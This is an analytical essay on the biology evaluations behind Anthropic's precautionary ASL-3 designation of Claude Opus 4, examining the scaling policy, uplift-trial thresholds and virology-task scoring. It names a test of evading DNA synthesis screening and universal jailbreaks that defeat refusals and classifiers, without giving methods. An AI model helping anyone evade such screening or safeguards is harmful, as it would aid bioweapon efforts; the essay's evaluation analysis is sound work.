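# The biology evidence behind the precautionary ASL-3 designation of Claude Opus 4

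## What did Anthropic decide about Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and by what rule?

The AI company Anthropic released two large language models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 22 May 2025. Opus 4 was the more capable model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), it cost developers five times as much as Sonnet 4, and only Sonnet 4 was available without a paid plan.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic put under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the baseline for every earlier Claude model. It ruled out a need for the stricter ASL-4 for both models.

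Anthropic treated the two models differently because of concerns about weapons, in practice biological weapons. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help a person with basic technical training to obtain one, but it did not claim to have shown that the model could do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the document of test results that accompanied the release, calls ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 had improved too little in the relevant abilities to need the same treatment.

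### The policy and its standards

The levels come from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy in which Anthropic ties the safeguards around a model to the harm the model could help to cause. The first version dates from September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the release, applied to Opus 4. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

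That rule has two parts. A Capability Threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards are no longer enough. An ASL Standard is the set of safeguards that a threshold requires. Anthropic also uses the ASL labels loosely for the abilities, so an "ASL-3 evaluation" is a test for abilities that would require the ASL-3 Standard.

Each standard covers both deployment, which concerns misuse by the model's users, and security, which concerns theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and defends the weights against opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 as Anthropic implemented it adds classifiers, which are separate language models that read each conversation in real time and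 block a narrow class of harmful content. It also requires security strong enough to protect the weights from criminal groups, terrorist organisations and other non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

### The threshold

The relevant threshold for Opus 4 is CBRN-3 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Anthropic defines it as the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds in obtaining ...". These would-be attackers have some training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, as well as funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialist expertise at the start. The threshold depends on how much further they would get with full access to the model than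 with the online resources of 2023.

A summary table in the same document words the threshold slightly differently, as the ability to help such people "create/obtain and deploy" the weapons. Significant help with any one stage would be enough under the first wording, but the second requires help that extends all the way through deployment. Anthropic refers readers to the first wording for the full definition, so presumably that one governs, but the system card uses the second. The choice of wording could determine whether a model that is strong at some stages and weak at others meets the threshold.

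Neither wording specifies how much help is "significant". Anthropic says in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of capabilities that would prompt stronger safeguards and plans to share the list with government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

CBRN-4, the threshold above CBRN-3, would call for ASL-4. It concerns state weapons programmes with moderate resources and their own expert teams. Under Anthropic's working definition, a model reaches CBRN-4 if it would raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team.

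### The threat that Anthropic had in mind

The ASL-3 scenario involves people with something like an undergraduate science degree who get help from the model over a long project. Anthropic developed this scenario with biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte, the research organisation SecureBio and elsewhere. Anthropic reports that these specialists thought making such weapons takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, fails easily and often has one or more steps where people get stuck. Most of the ways a model could add to the risk therefore involve repeated exchanges over a long time. A single fact that anyone can look up adds little, and the ASL-3 safeguards do not aim to suppress such facts.

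They target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's refusals and the classifiers around it. Anthropic explains in the change log of version 2.2 that its CBRN-3 scenarios involve large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights. The company concentrates on the weapons with the largest consequences, and gives pandemics as an example.

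Anthropic measures each model against what the internet offered in 2023. If the baseline were the internet at the time of testing, it would already include the previous year's chatbots, and a series of small increases could add up to a large risk without any one of them looking alarming. A fixed date avoids this, but it makes measurement harder because nobody can give test participants the internet of 2023. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is difficult in practice.

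### Who bears the burden of proof

Under version 2.2 of the policy, a model may stay under ASL-2 only if Anthropic can show that it is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. If the company cannot show this, the policy states, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A model therefore moves up to ASL-3 when the evidence is unclear, even if no test has shown that it crossed the threshold. Anthropic restated the rule in its announcement of the ASL-3 safeguards, which applies the higher standard to models that reach the thresholds and also "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them".

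The showing that Anthropic requires of itself has four parts:

- a convincing account of the most likely and most serious ways in which people could misuse the model;
- tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- a demonstration that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources cannot draw those skills out of it;
- an informal forecast of how much further training and better prompting will raise the scores before the next full round of testing.

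The last two concern how the model could be changed. Anthropic has to allow for someone stealing the model, or adapting it through one of the company's own fine-tuning products, and then improving it with widely available techniques, so a score somewhat below the dangerous level may not be low enough.

The policy does not specify how far below the threshold counts as "sufficiently far". Its first version called for a sixfold buffer, in terms of model scale, between a model and the threshold. Anthropic replaced that figure with judgement in October 2024, on the ground that the science of evaluation was too immature to say what the buffer should be. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic acknowledges that there may be "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

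Once Anthropic treats a model as past the threshold, it must apply the ASL-3 safeguards and run a further assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. Anthropic therefore could not release Opus 4 without confirming that it did not need ASL-4.

### How the tests feed the rule

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in evaluations. A rule-out evaluation tests a task that a dangerous model would have to manage, so a low enough score shows that a model is below a threshold. A high score proves much less, because the task is only a small part of what a dangerous model would have to do. A rule-in evaluation is a harder test, typically a trial with human participants, on which a high enough score shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in evaluations are costly and complicated to run, and most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations.

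A model can score too high on rule-out tests for Anthropic to clear it, even though no rule-in test shows that it is dangerous. Such a model gets ASL-3, because the burden of proof is on ruling out the danger. In May 2025, Anthropic aimed to rule out ASL-4 for both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and to rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

These tests can understate a model's ability, because a model that refuses a question scores zero even if it could have answered correctly. Where it could, Anthropic therefore tested helpful-only models, versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. The policy requires such tests, on the assumption that attackers may find a jailbreak or steal the weights. Anthropic also gave the models search and specialist software where the task called for it, rewrote prompts after studying failures, and in most evaluations let the models reason at length before answering.

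Anthropic ran the tests on many snapshots, copies of each model saved at different points in training. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic compiled the scores from all the snapshots in its internal report. The figures in the public system card come from the final, deployed model unless otherwise noted, so the people who made the decision may have seen higher scores than the public has. They also saw more results, because Anthropic withholds some CBRN thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish.

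### Who decided

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, evaluates the model and writes up its findings in a Capability Report. A second internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, independently reviews and criticises the report. The report and the review then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two people make the determination and, before the company goes ahead, share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

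Anthropic consulted external experts on the final results, and two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, tested Opus 4 before its release, but none of them had a vote in the decision. The system card's section on the institutes' work contains no results. The public evidence is therefore mostly Anthropic's account of its own product. Contractors and partner organisations wrote or graded several of the tests.

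### Why biology carried the decision

CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published case rests on biological weapons alone. Because Anthropic gave priority to biology, it ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on analysis from the British and American institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it has worked since February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic, which publishes none of the results. The new classifiers used as safeguards also covered only biological weapons at launch.

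Under version 2.2, the one other capability that would require part of ASL-3 was fully automating the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. A model that could do this would need ASL-3 security, but Anthropic found that neither model could. The policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability but committed Anthropic to keep assessing it.

The biology evidence in the system card consists of ten tests. Anthropic assigns six to ASL-3 and three to ASL-4. The remaining test, on DNA synthesis screening, appears in the results but in neither of the lists that sort the tests by level.

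| Test | What it examines | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons acquisition uplift trial | Whether people write better plans for acquiring a weapon with the model than with the internet alone | ASL-3 |
| Expert red teaming | How far the model could assist a weapons effort, in the judgement of biosecurity specialists | ASL-3 |
| Long-form virology tasks | Whether the model can complete long virology tasks on its own, with software tools | ASL-3 |
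| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Questions with text and images about problems in virology laboratory work | ASL-3 |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | How the model's answers to sensitive questions compare with those of experts | ASL-3 |
| LAB-Bench subset | Multiple-choice questions on practical molecular biology | ASL-3 |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | Whether the model could defeat the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order | Not assigned |
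| Creative biology | Unusual engineering problems that involve harmless biological systems | ASL-4 |
| Short-horizon computational biology tasks | Multi-step analysis and design with bioinformatics software | ASL-4 |
| ASL-4 expert red teaming | Whether the model could help experts to develop new kinds of biological threat | ASL-4 |

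## How much did Claude help people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon?

The bioweapons acquisition uplift trial measured how well people did a task with Claude's help. In most of the ten biology tests, Claude worked on problems alone or answered questions from specialists. The trial is therefore the test closest to the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns how much a model adds to what people with basic training could do without it.

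### How the trial worked

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, as a hypothetical attacker might. The control group had basic internet resources. The other participants also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. They could use its Research tools and extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Everyone could use other software, but Anthropic gave no hints about how to use it.

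Deloitte graded the plans on a detailed rubric covering the key steps of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic has not published the rubric, and says only in general terms that the grading of such long tasks measures how close a plan came, biomolecularly, to a working solution. The uplift is the average score of a group with Claude divided by the average score of the control group, so an uplift of 1× would mean that Claude made no difference.

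Anthropic hired the participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply contract workers to AI developers. Its summary of the results calls them novices, but it does not describe their education. It also does not report how it assigned people to the groups, or whether the graders knew which plans came from people with access to Claude. In a group of nine, one or two people who knew some biology could shift the average noticeably.

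Few outside results exist for comparison. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed this trial for Anthropic and no human uplift trial for the six other companies it compared, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A similarly designed 2023 experiment found no statistically significant difference between attack plans people wrote with language models and those they wrote with the internet alone. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites that experiment and attributes the change in results since then to better models.

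### What the participants scored

The control group averaged 25% ± 13%. Participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53×. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, who used an earlier and probably weaker snapshot of that model, averaged 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70×. (The rounded averages give 2.52 and 1.68, so Anthropic presumably divided the unrounded ones.)

Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical failure, meaning an error serious enough to make the whole plan fail in reality. An average of 63% is still possible because the rubric evidently gives credit for the correct parts of a plan, even if the plan fails at one essential step. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, which covers the model that preceded the Claude 4 pair, reports that one participant in an earlier trial scored 91%, but nobody in that round of trials produced a convincing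 plan without critical failures.

A score on this rubric is therefore not a probability of success, and an uplift of 2.53× does not mean that an attacker would be 2.53 times as likely to succeed. The true ratio could be much larger or much smaller. Suppose, as a toy example, that a plan has five essential steps and that people get each step right independently, with a probability equal to their group's average score. The control group would get all five right about once in a thousand attempts and the Opus 4 group about once in ten, so a 2.5-fold increase in score would correspond to about a hundredfold increase in the chance of a sound plan. But if nearly everyone fails the same step, Claude could raise the scores on all the other steps without making any more plans work.

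Anthropic reported in September 2025 that participants with the Claude 4 models, and especially with Opus 4, wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures than the control group did. So Claude did more than help people score points on the harmless parts of the rubric. Every plan still had at least one critical failure, but the groups were small. If nine people out of nine fail, the true rate of failure-free plans could still be as high as about 28% at the 95% confidence level. The result is therefore good evidence that people with Opus 4 do not routinely write workable plans in two days, but weak evidence that they never do.

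### Where Anthropic drew the lines

Anthropic set two thresholds for the trial. An uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk at an acceptable level, and an uplift of 5× or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk. Anthropic did not say what a result between the two would mean.

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below the 2.8× threshold, so on a literal reading the model passed. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". The control group averaged 25%, so an uplift of 2.8× would have required an average of 70%, and the Opus 4 group was seven points short of that. The conclusion follows from the burden of proof in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which left Anthropic to judge whether a tenth below the threshold was far enough. Anthropic decided that it was not, but accepted Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70×.

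According to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic's threat analysis originally produced the 2.8× and 5× figures for a "real-world" uplift trial, in which people would have to obtain materials and equipment, work with their hands and persist through setbacks, as well as planning. Anthropic applied similar figures to the trial of written plans to be conservative. The reasoning seems to be that planning is easier than doing, so a given uplift on paper should mean less uplift in practice, and a model that stays below 2.8× on paper should be safer still in practice. That is plausible, but the toy example shows how it could fail.

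Applying the 5× threshold to written plans instead of real attacks creates an arithmetical problem. An attacker's real chance of success presumably starts low, and a chance of 1% can easily rise fivefold to 5%. But the control group in the trial scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have achieved more than 4× uplift.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, raised this objection three weeks after the release. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They point out that a 125% requirement could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but that Anthropic does not state the range. They also could not tell where the thresholds came from. Some secrecy about a weapons test is reasonable, in their view, since the rubric itself might be useful to an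 attacker. It is harder to see how the range of possible scores could be, and without such details outsiders have to take the result on trust. (Anthropic does share its full assessment with its outside testing partners.)

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card suggests that scores probably could not exceed 100% by much, if at all. Before that model's trial, Anthropic set an average of 80% in the group with Claude as the sign of ASL-3 capabilities. It took scores below 50% to suggest that several key steps were wrong. Both figures seem to be marks out of 100. They are also easier to use than the ratios, because a model can reach them. By that older standard, the Opus 4 group's 63% was between the two thresholds and well below the one for ASL-3.

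The 80% bar does not appear as such in the Claude 4 card, though it may survive in the undefined phrase "raw uplift ≥ 0.8". The phrase has at least three possible meanings:

- It could be the plain difference between the two averages. Opus 4's raw uplift would then be 0.38, and a result of 0.8 would need an average of 105%, which is impossible for the same reason as before.
- It could be the difference divided by the score with Claude, a formula that Ho and Berg suggest, though they find it less natural. An uplift of 5× gives exactly 0.8 on this formula whatever the control score, since 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Opus 4's result would be 0.60.
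- It could be the old 80% average under a new name, in which case Opus 4's figure is 0.63.

The second meaning fits the algebra best. It also fits the wording, because Anthropic puts the phrase in brackets right after "5×", as though it were the same threshold in other units. But under that meaning, the threshold is just as unreachable as 5×. Only the third meaning gives a threshold that a model could have crossed in this trial.

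| Threshold | Average needed with Claude, if the control group scores 25% | Uplift this represents |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the acceptable range | 70% | 2.8× |
| Average that indicated ASL-3 in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial | 80% | 3.2× |
| "Raw uplift" of 0.8, as a plain difference | 105% | 4.2× |
| Significant additional risk | 125% | 5× |

Stein-Perlman (2025), who writes AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, calls the trial's thresholds "absurd" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* and complains that Anthropic mostly does not explain what its thresholds mean. "Absurd" seems fair for the 5× threshold. The control group scored 25% and the maximum score was 100%, so the largest possible uplift was 4×. Anthropic typically uses human uplift trials as rule-in evaluations, but under the 5× threshold this one could only rule out the capability or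 be inconclusive. The 2.8× threshold was reachable, and it was the one that mattered for the decision in May 2025.

In Anthropic's defence, critics can fault its thresholds only because it published them. Ho and Berg note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk thresholds for any of their individual biology tests.

### How precise is the figure of 2.53×?

Anthropic does not explain what its ± figures mean. They could be standard deviations, which describe how widely individual participants' scores were spread, or the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals, which describe how far off the group's average might be. Anthropic also did not publish an interval for the uplift itself, so the intervals below are a rough calculation from its published averages, assuming nine people in each group.

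If ± 13% is a standard deviation, the standard error of each average is 13 divided by the square root of 9, or about 4.3 percentage points. That is 7% of the Opus 4 group's score of 63% and 17% of the control group's score of 25%. The relative error of the ratio between the scores is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors, or about 19%. On a logarithmic scale, the usual one for ratios, the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by about 1.44 gives an interval of about 1.8× to 3.6×.

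If ± 13% is already the half-width of a 95% interval, the relative errors are 21% and 52%, which combine to 56%. Multiplying and dividing the estimate by about 1.75 then gives an interval of roughly 1.4× to 4.4×.

(The figures could in principle be standard errors, but this is hard to believe. The standard deviation in the control group would be 39 points, and with an average of 25% nearly everyone would have had to score close to zero or close to full marks.)

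Both intervals contain 2.8×, so the trial could not establish that Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range. If we treat the calculation as a probability distribution for the true uplift and use no other information, the chance that it exceeds 2.8× is around 30% on the standard-deviation reading and 36% on the half-width reading, so "unable to rule out" is a fair description.

The same calculation leaves little doubt that Claude helped. The Opus 4 group scored 38 points higher than the control group, and the 95% interval for that difference is about 26 to 50 points if ± is a standard deviation, or about 20 to 56 points if it is a half-width. The trial doesn't settle whether the uplift was above or below the 2.8× line. For Sonnet 4, the interval for the uplift is about 1.2× to 2.5× if ± is a standard deviation, or just under 1× to about 3× if it is a half-width.

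Most of the uncertainty about Opus 4's uplift comes from the control group. Uplift is the Opus 4 group's average score divided by the control group's. Because the control average is the smaller number, an error of a few points in it changes the result much more than the same error in the Opus 4 average. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been exactly 2.8×. It would have been enough for one of the group's nine participants to score 22 points lower.

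This sensitivity matters more because the control group used the internet as it was during the trial, while Anthropic wants to measure against a 2023 baseline. If newer search tools and web pages raised the control group's average by even three points, Opus 4 was above 2.8× relative to that baseline. Anthropic does not report correcting for this.

If the averages stayed the same and ± denotes a standard deviation, the trial would have needed close to 120 people per group for the whole interval to fall below 2.8×. With nine per group, a model's measured uplift has to be below about 1.9× to meet the same standard, so the practical threshold for a trial of this size was well below the published one. Anthropic did not put it this way, but its verdict on Opus 4 matches the result of applying that lower threshold.

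### The regrading of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

None of those intervals includes the uncertainty introduced by the graders. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that the choice of rubric may matter as much as the choice of participants.

Anthropic ran two controlled trials on variants of that model, one with contractors from Sepal and the other with Anthropic employees. Each trial involved 12 hours of work over two days. The contractors' scores averaged 24% ± 9% without Claude and 50% ± 21% with it, while the employees' scores averaged 27% ± 9% without it and 57% ± 20% with it. The uplift was about 2.1× in both groups, which Anthropic took as support for keeping the model at ASL-2.

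Three months later, the Claude 4 system card put the uplift of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.53×. Anthropic attributes the new figure to an updated rubric from Deloitte, but does not explain what changed or give new averages for the two groups. If the control group's average stayed near 25%, where it was in the Claude 4 trial, the average with Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have dropped to about 38%, at least 12 points lower than under the old rubric. That would mean Deloitte had become stricter about plans written with a model's help. But this is an inference, and higher marks for the control group would also have lowered the ratio.

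| Model | Participants | Internet alone | With Claude | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original rubric | Sepal contractors | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original rubric | Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, updated rubric | Not specified | Not published | Not published | 1.53× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SepalAI and Mercor contractors | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
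| Claude Opus 4 | SepalAI and Mercor contractors | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

The new rubric may well be better, but it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift by almost 0.6, about twice the distance between Opus 4's result and the 2.8× threshold, and the thresholds were not adjusted. If the old rubric had inflated Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the figure would have been about 3.5×. That corresponds to an average in the high 80s, which would also have exceeded the pre-registered 80% threshold. The proportion might not have held, since scores near the top of a scale have less room to rise. Still, Opus 4 was below the 2.8× threshold under the new Deloitte rubric and quite possibly would have been above it under the previous one.

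The regrading also changes how the models compare. On the new rubric, Opus 4's uplift is well above its predecessor's 1.53×, and Sonnet 4's is slightly above it. If the new results were compared with the predecessor's old score of 2.1×, Opus 4 would seem to have improved only modestly and Sonnet 4 would seem to have got worse.

In a later trial for Claude Opus 4.5, a successor to Opus 4, Anthropic asked experts with PhD-level training to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, a task it uses to test for ASL-4. Deloitte again wrote the rubric. This time Anthropic pre-registered an uplift above 2×, which a model could reach, as an important signal of rising capability. It also pre-registered a second signal, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 among the people with Claude. This second signal addresses a weakness of the score, which can reach 91%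 even when the plan fails. Opus 4 had an uplift of 1.82× on this task and an average of 8.36 critical failures, while Opus 4.5 had an uplift of 1.97× and an average of 5.8. These uplifts are not comparable with the 2.53× from the acquisition trial, because both the participants and the task were different.

The control group's score in the expert trials also depends on the time allowed. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the control average rose from about 27% to about 34%, judging by the published scores and ratios. Anthropic acknowledged the difference and divided each model's score by that of its own control group, which is fair. Measured against the two-day control group, Opus 4.5's uplift would have been about 2.4×, well above the 2× signal, but this would have overstated the uplift because Opus 4.5's users had two extra days. The attackers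 in Anthropic's ASL-3 scenario have up to a year. More time might let people without Claude catch up, or it might let people with Claude find and fix the errors that spoiled every plan in the two-day trial.

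## How well did the models perform virology tasks on their own?

In the acquisition trial, people wrote the plans with Claude's help, so the scores depended partly on how well each participant used the model. In the long-form virology tasks, the model works as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps with software tools and without a person directing it. Anthropic developed the tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and the scientific consulting firm Signature Science.

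The two tasks involve different pathogens, which Anthropic does not name. Each task has one part on designing molecular sequences and another on laboratory protocols. The model does all of this on a computer, so a high score shows that it can produce correct designs and protocols, but does not show whether a novice could carry them out.

A model succeeds only if it gets every subtask right. This is stricter than the rubric in the acquisition trial, where a plan could earn most of the marks and still fail. Requiring every subtask to be right also means that a small gain in reliability on each one can raise the success rate a lot. Anthropic does not give the number of subtasks, but an earlier version of the test had 13. If a model got each of 13 subtasks right 90% of the time, independently, it would complete all of them in about 25% of its attempts. At 95% reliability, that would rise to about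 51%.

### Where the scores fell

Anthropic counts a score below 50% on the test towards ruling out ASL-3 capabilities, and a score above 80% towards ruling them in. A model that scores between the two needs further evaluation.

| Model | Task 1 ("max of 5") | Task 2 ("pass@5") |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 (middle zone) | 0.635 (middle zone) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.83 (above the rule-in line) | 0.720 (middle zone) |

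Only Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold, and only on task 1. Neither model scored below the rule-out threshold on either task, so the results could not rule out the capability in either model. Anthropic wrote that the Opus 4 results increased its concern and that it believed Sonnet 4 was still below the rule-in threshold. Sonnet 4 was below that threshold, but the burden of proof was on ruling the capability out.

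Opus 4 had stayed within Anthropic's threshold in the acquisition trial. On the virology tasks, it crossed a "rule-in" threshold, meant to identify a model with ASL-3 capabilities, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had them. The May 2025 system card does not explain whether a model must pass 80% on both tasks or only one. Later system cards, including Claude Opus 4.5's, add that a rule-in result does not automatically settle the question, because the final decision depends on all the evidence.

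### What "max of 5" and "pass@5" measure

Both scores come from giving the model five attempts. Anthropic does not define "pass@5" or "max of 5", but in machine learning pass@5 usually means the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds. "Max of 5" usually means the highest score among the five, which makes sense if the graders give partial credit.

On that reading, Opus 4's best attempt at task 1 earned 83% of the available credit. Partial credit is consistent with Anthropic's general account of how it grades long tasks, but less consistent with the requirement that every subtask be correct. The score may record partial progress, with only a perfect score counting as success. In any case, the two measures differ, so the scores do not show that Opus 4 was better at task 1 than at task 2. Anthropic nevertheless applied the same 50% and 80% thresholds to both.

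Pass@5 can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If attempts are independent and each either passes with probability *p* or fails, then all five fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁵, and pass@5 is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. Solving for *p* gives the figures below.

| Pass@5 on task 2 | Chance that a single attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% (rule-out line) | 13% |
| 63.5% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 18% |
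| 72% (Claude Opus 4) | 22% |
| 80% (rule-in line) | 28% |

Opus 4 would complete the task in 20% to 25% of its attempts. Its 8.5-point lead over Sonnet 4 would shrink to about 4 points when measured per attempt.

This is only an illustration, because problems usually differ in difficulty. Suppose task 2 contains many separate problems, and Opus 4 solves 72% of them every time and never solves the rest. Its pass@5 would still be 0.72, but a single attempt would succeed 72% of the time. Anthropic has not published the true figure for a single attempt, which could be anywhere from 22% to 72%.

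If the scores of separate attempts at task 1 follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Opus 4's best score was three points above the rule-in line, so its average score was probably below the line if the standard deviation was more than about 2.6 points. Sonnet 4's best score was five points above the rule-out line, so its average score was probably below that line if the standard deviation was more than about 4.3 points. Standard deviations that large would not be unusual, so both models might well have landed one zone lower if Anthropic had scored task 1 by the average attempt.

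### Should the best of five attempts count?

Counting the best attempt makes sense when the goal is to rule out a danger, because five failures are stronger evidence than one that a model lacks an ability. Attackers can also run a model many times at little cost. If a model succeeds occasionally, better prompting or further training may make it succeed regularly.

The case is weaker for the rule-in line. Anthropic says rule-in evaluations typically require "consistent, reliable performance", but a model could reach a pass@5 of 80% while failing nearly three attempts out of four, which I would not call consistent.

 

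The best attempt also overstates what the model offers to the people in the CBRN-3 scenario. Someone with basic technical training usually couldn't tell which of five different answers was correct, and picking one at random would give the same chance of success as a single attempt. On Anthropic's creative biology test, a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic considers the average more faithful for the same reason, since an adversary could not verify which answers were right.

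In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, Anthropic notes that success at hacking over many attempts may not directly help novices who need the model to do everything, although it could help experts. This should apply even more to virology, because a hacker can often see at once whether an attempt has worked, but checking a laboratory protocol takes time, materials and skill.

### Which part of the work improved

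On both tasks, Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic attributes these gains mainly to sequence design. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1, a small update to Opus 4, gives separate scores for sequence design and protocols. On task 1, Opus 4 scored 0.98 for sequence design and 0.85 for protocols. On task 2, it scored 0.91 and 0.79.

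In each case, multiplying the sequence design score by the protocol score gives the overall score, apart from rounding: 0.98 × 0.85 is 0.83, and 0.91 × 0.79 is 0.72. The same holds for Opus 4.1. Anthropic does not describe its formula, but multiplication would fit a test in which both parts have to be right. Opus 4's weaker protocol scores would then have capped its overall scores at 0.85 and 0.79, even with perfect sequence design.

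If Sonnet 4 was about as good as Opus 4 at protocols, it would have scored roughly 0.65 on sequence design in task 1 and 0.80 in task 2. The models would then differ mostly in how well they did computational work. That matters for the threat Anthropic has in mind, because a novice also needs reliable instructions for lab work, and the newer models had improved less at those.

If Anthropic calculated pass@5 for each part separately and then multiplied the results, the overall score could also be more generous than it looks, because the successful design and the successful protocol could come from different attempts. Under the same assumptions as before, Opus 4 would get the design right in about 38% of single attempts at task 2, the protocol right in about 27%, and both right in only about 10%, less than half the 22% in the simpler calculation.

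### Which versions of the models produced the scores

On task 1, the final models, which had been through safety training, scored higher than the helpful-only versions. Anthropic does not explain why. The result suggests that refusals barely lowered the scores on this task, and that safety training alone did not stop Opus 4 from doing it.

Sonnet 4 refused part of task 2, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version of the model for that part. The task 2 scores for both models are ceilings across several snapshots, meaning that they estimate the best performance Anthropic could get from each model. Perhaps no single version of Sonnet 4 would have scored 0.635.

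Opus 4.1 shows how much such choices can matter. It scored 0.67 on task 2, five points below Opus 4, a drop equal to more than half the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The whole drop was in sequence design. Anthropic at first described this as slightly poorer performance, but the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* later attributed it to the company not having used a helpful-only model for that evaluation.

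The published figures also vary between documents. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic changes Opus 4's score on task 2 from 0.720 to 0.75 without explanation. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 on task 1 and 0.88 on task 2. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic calls its strongest biology model at that point, scored 0.845 and 0.912. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.5 exceeded Sonnet 4.5 on both tasks, but its score on task 1 is lower.

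With this much variation, Opus 4's three-point margin over the rule-in line on task 1 is not very informative, because a repeat of the test could plausibly have put the model in the middle zone. The 28-point gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same task is much larger than any of these discrepancies, so it is good evidence that Opus 4 was the more capable model.

### Can the scores be compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's?

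Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% on task 1 and 63.5% on task 2, and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored lower on both. Three months before the Claude 4 release, Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on an earlier version of the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was therefore at least 14 points lower on task 1 than on the old version, and at least 6 points lower on task 2. Because of this drop, the 69.7% result doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was worse than its predecessor.

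The old and new scores are not comparable. The earlier version was a single evaluation, which Anthropic had developed with SecureBio and Deloitte but not Signature Science. Anthropic described it as an approximation of a full pathway for acquiring a virus, and the new tasks as individual tasks related to that process. Anthropic also calculated the 69.7% using what it called the most conservative approach to scoring, and did not report what other approaches would have given.

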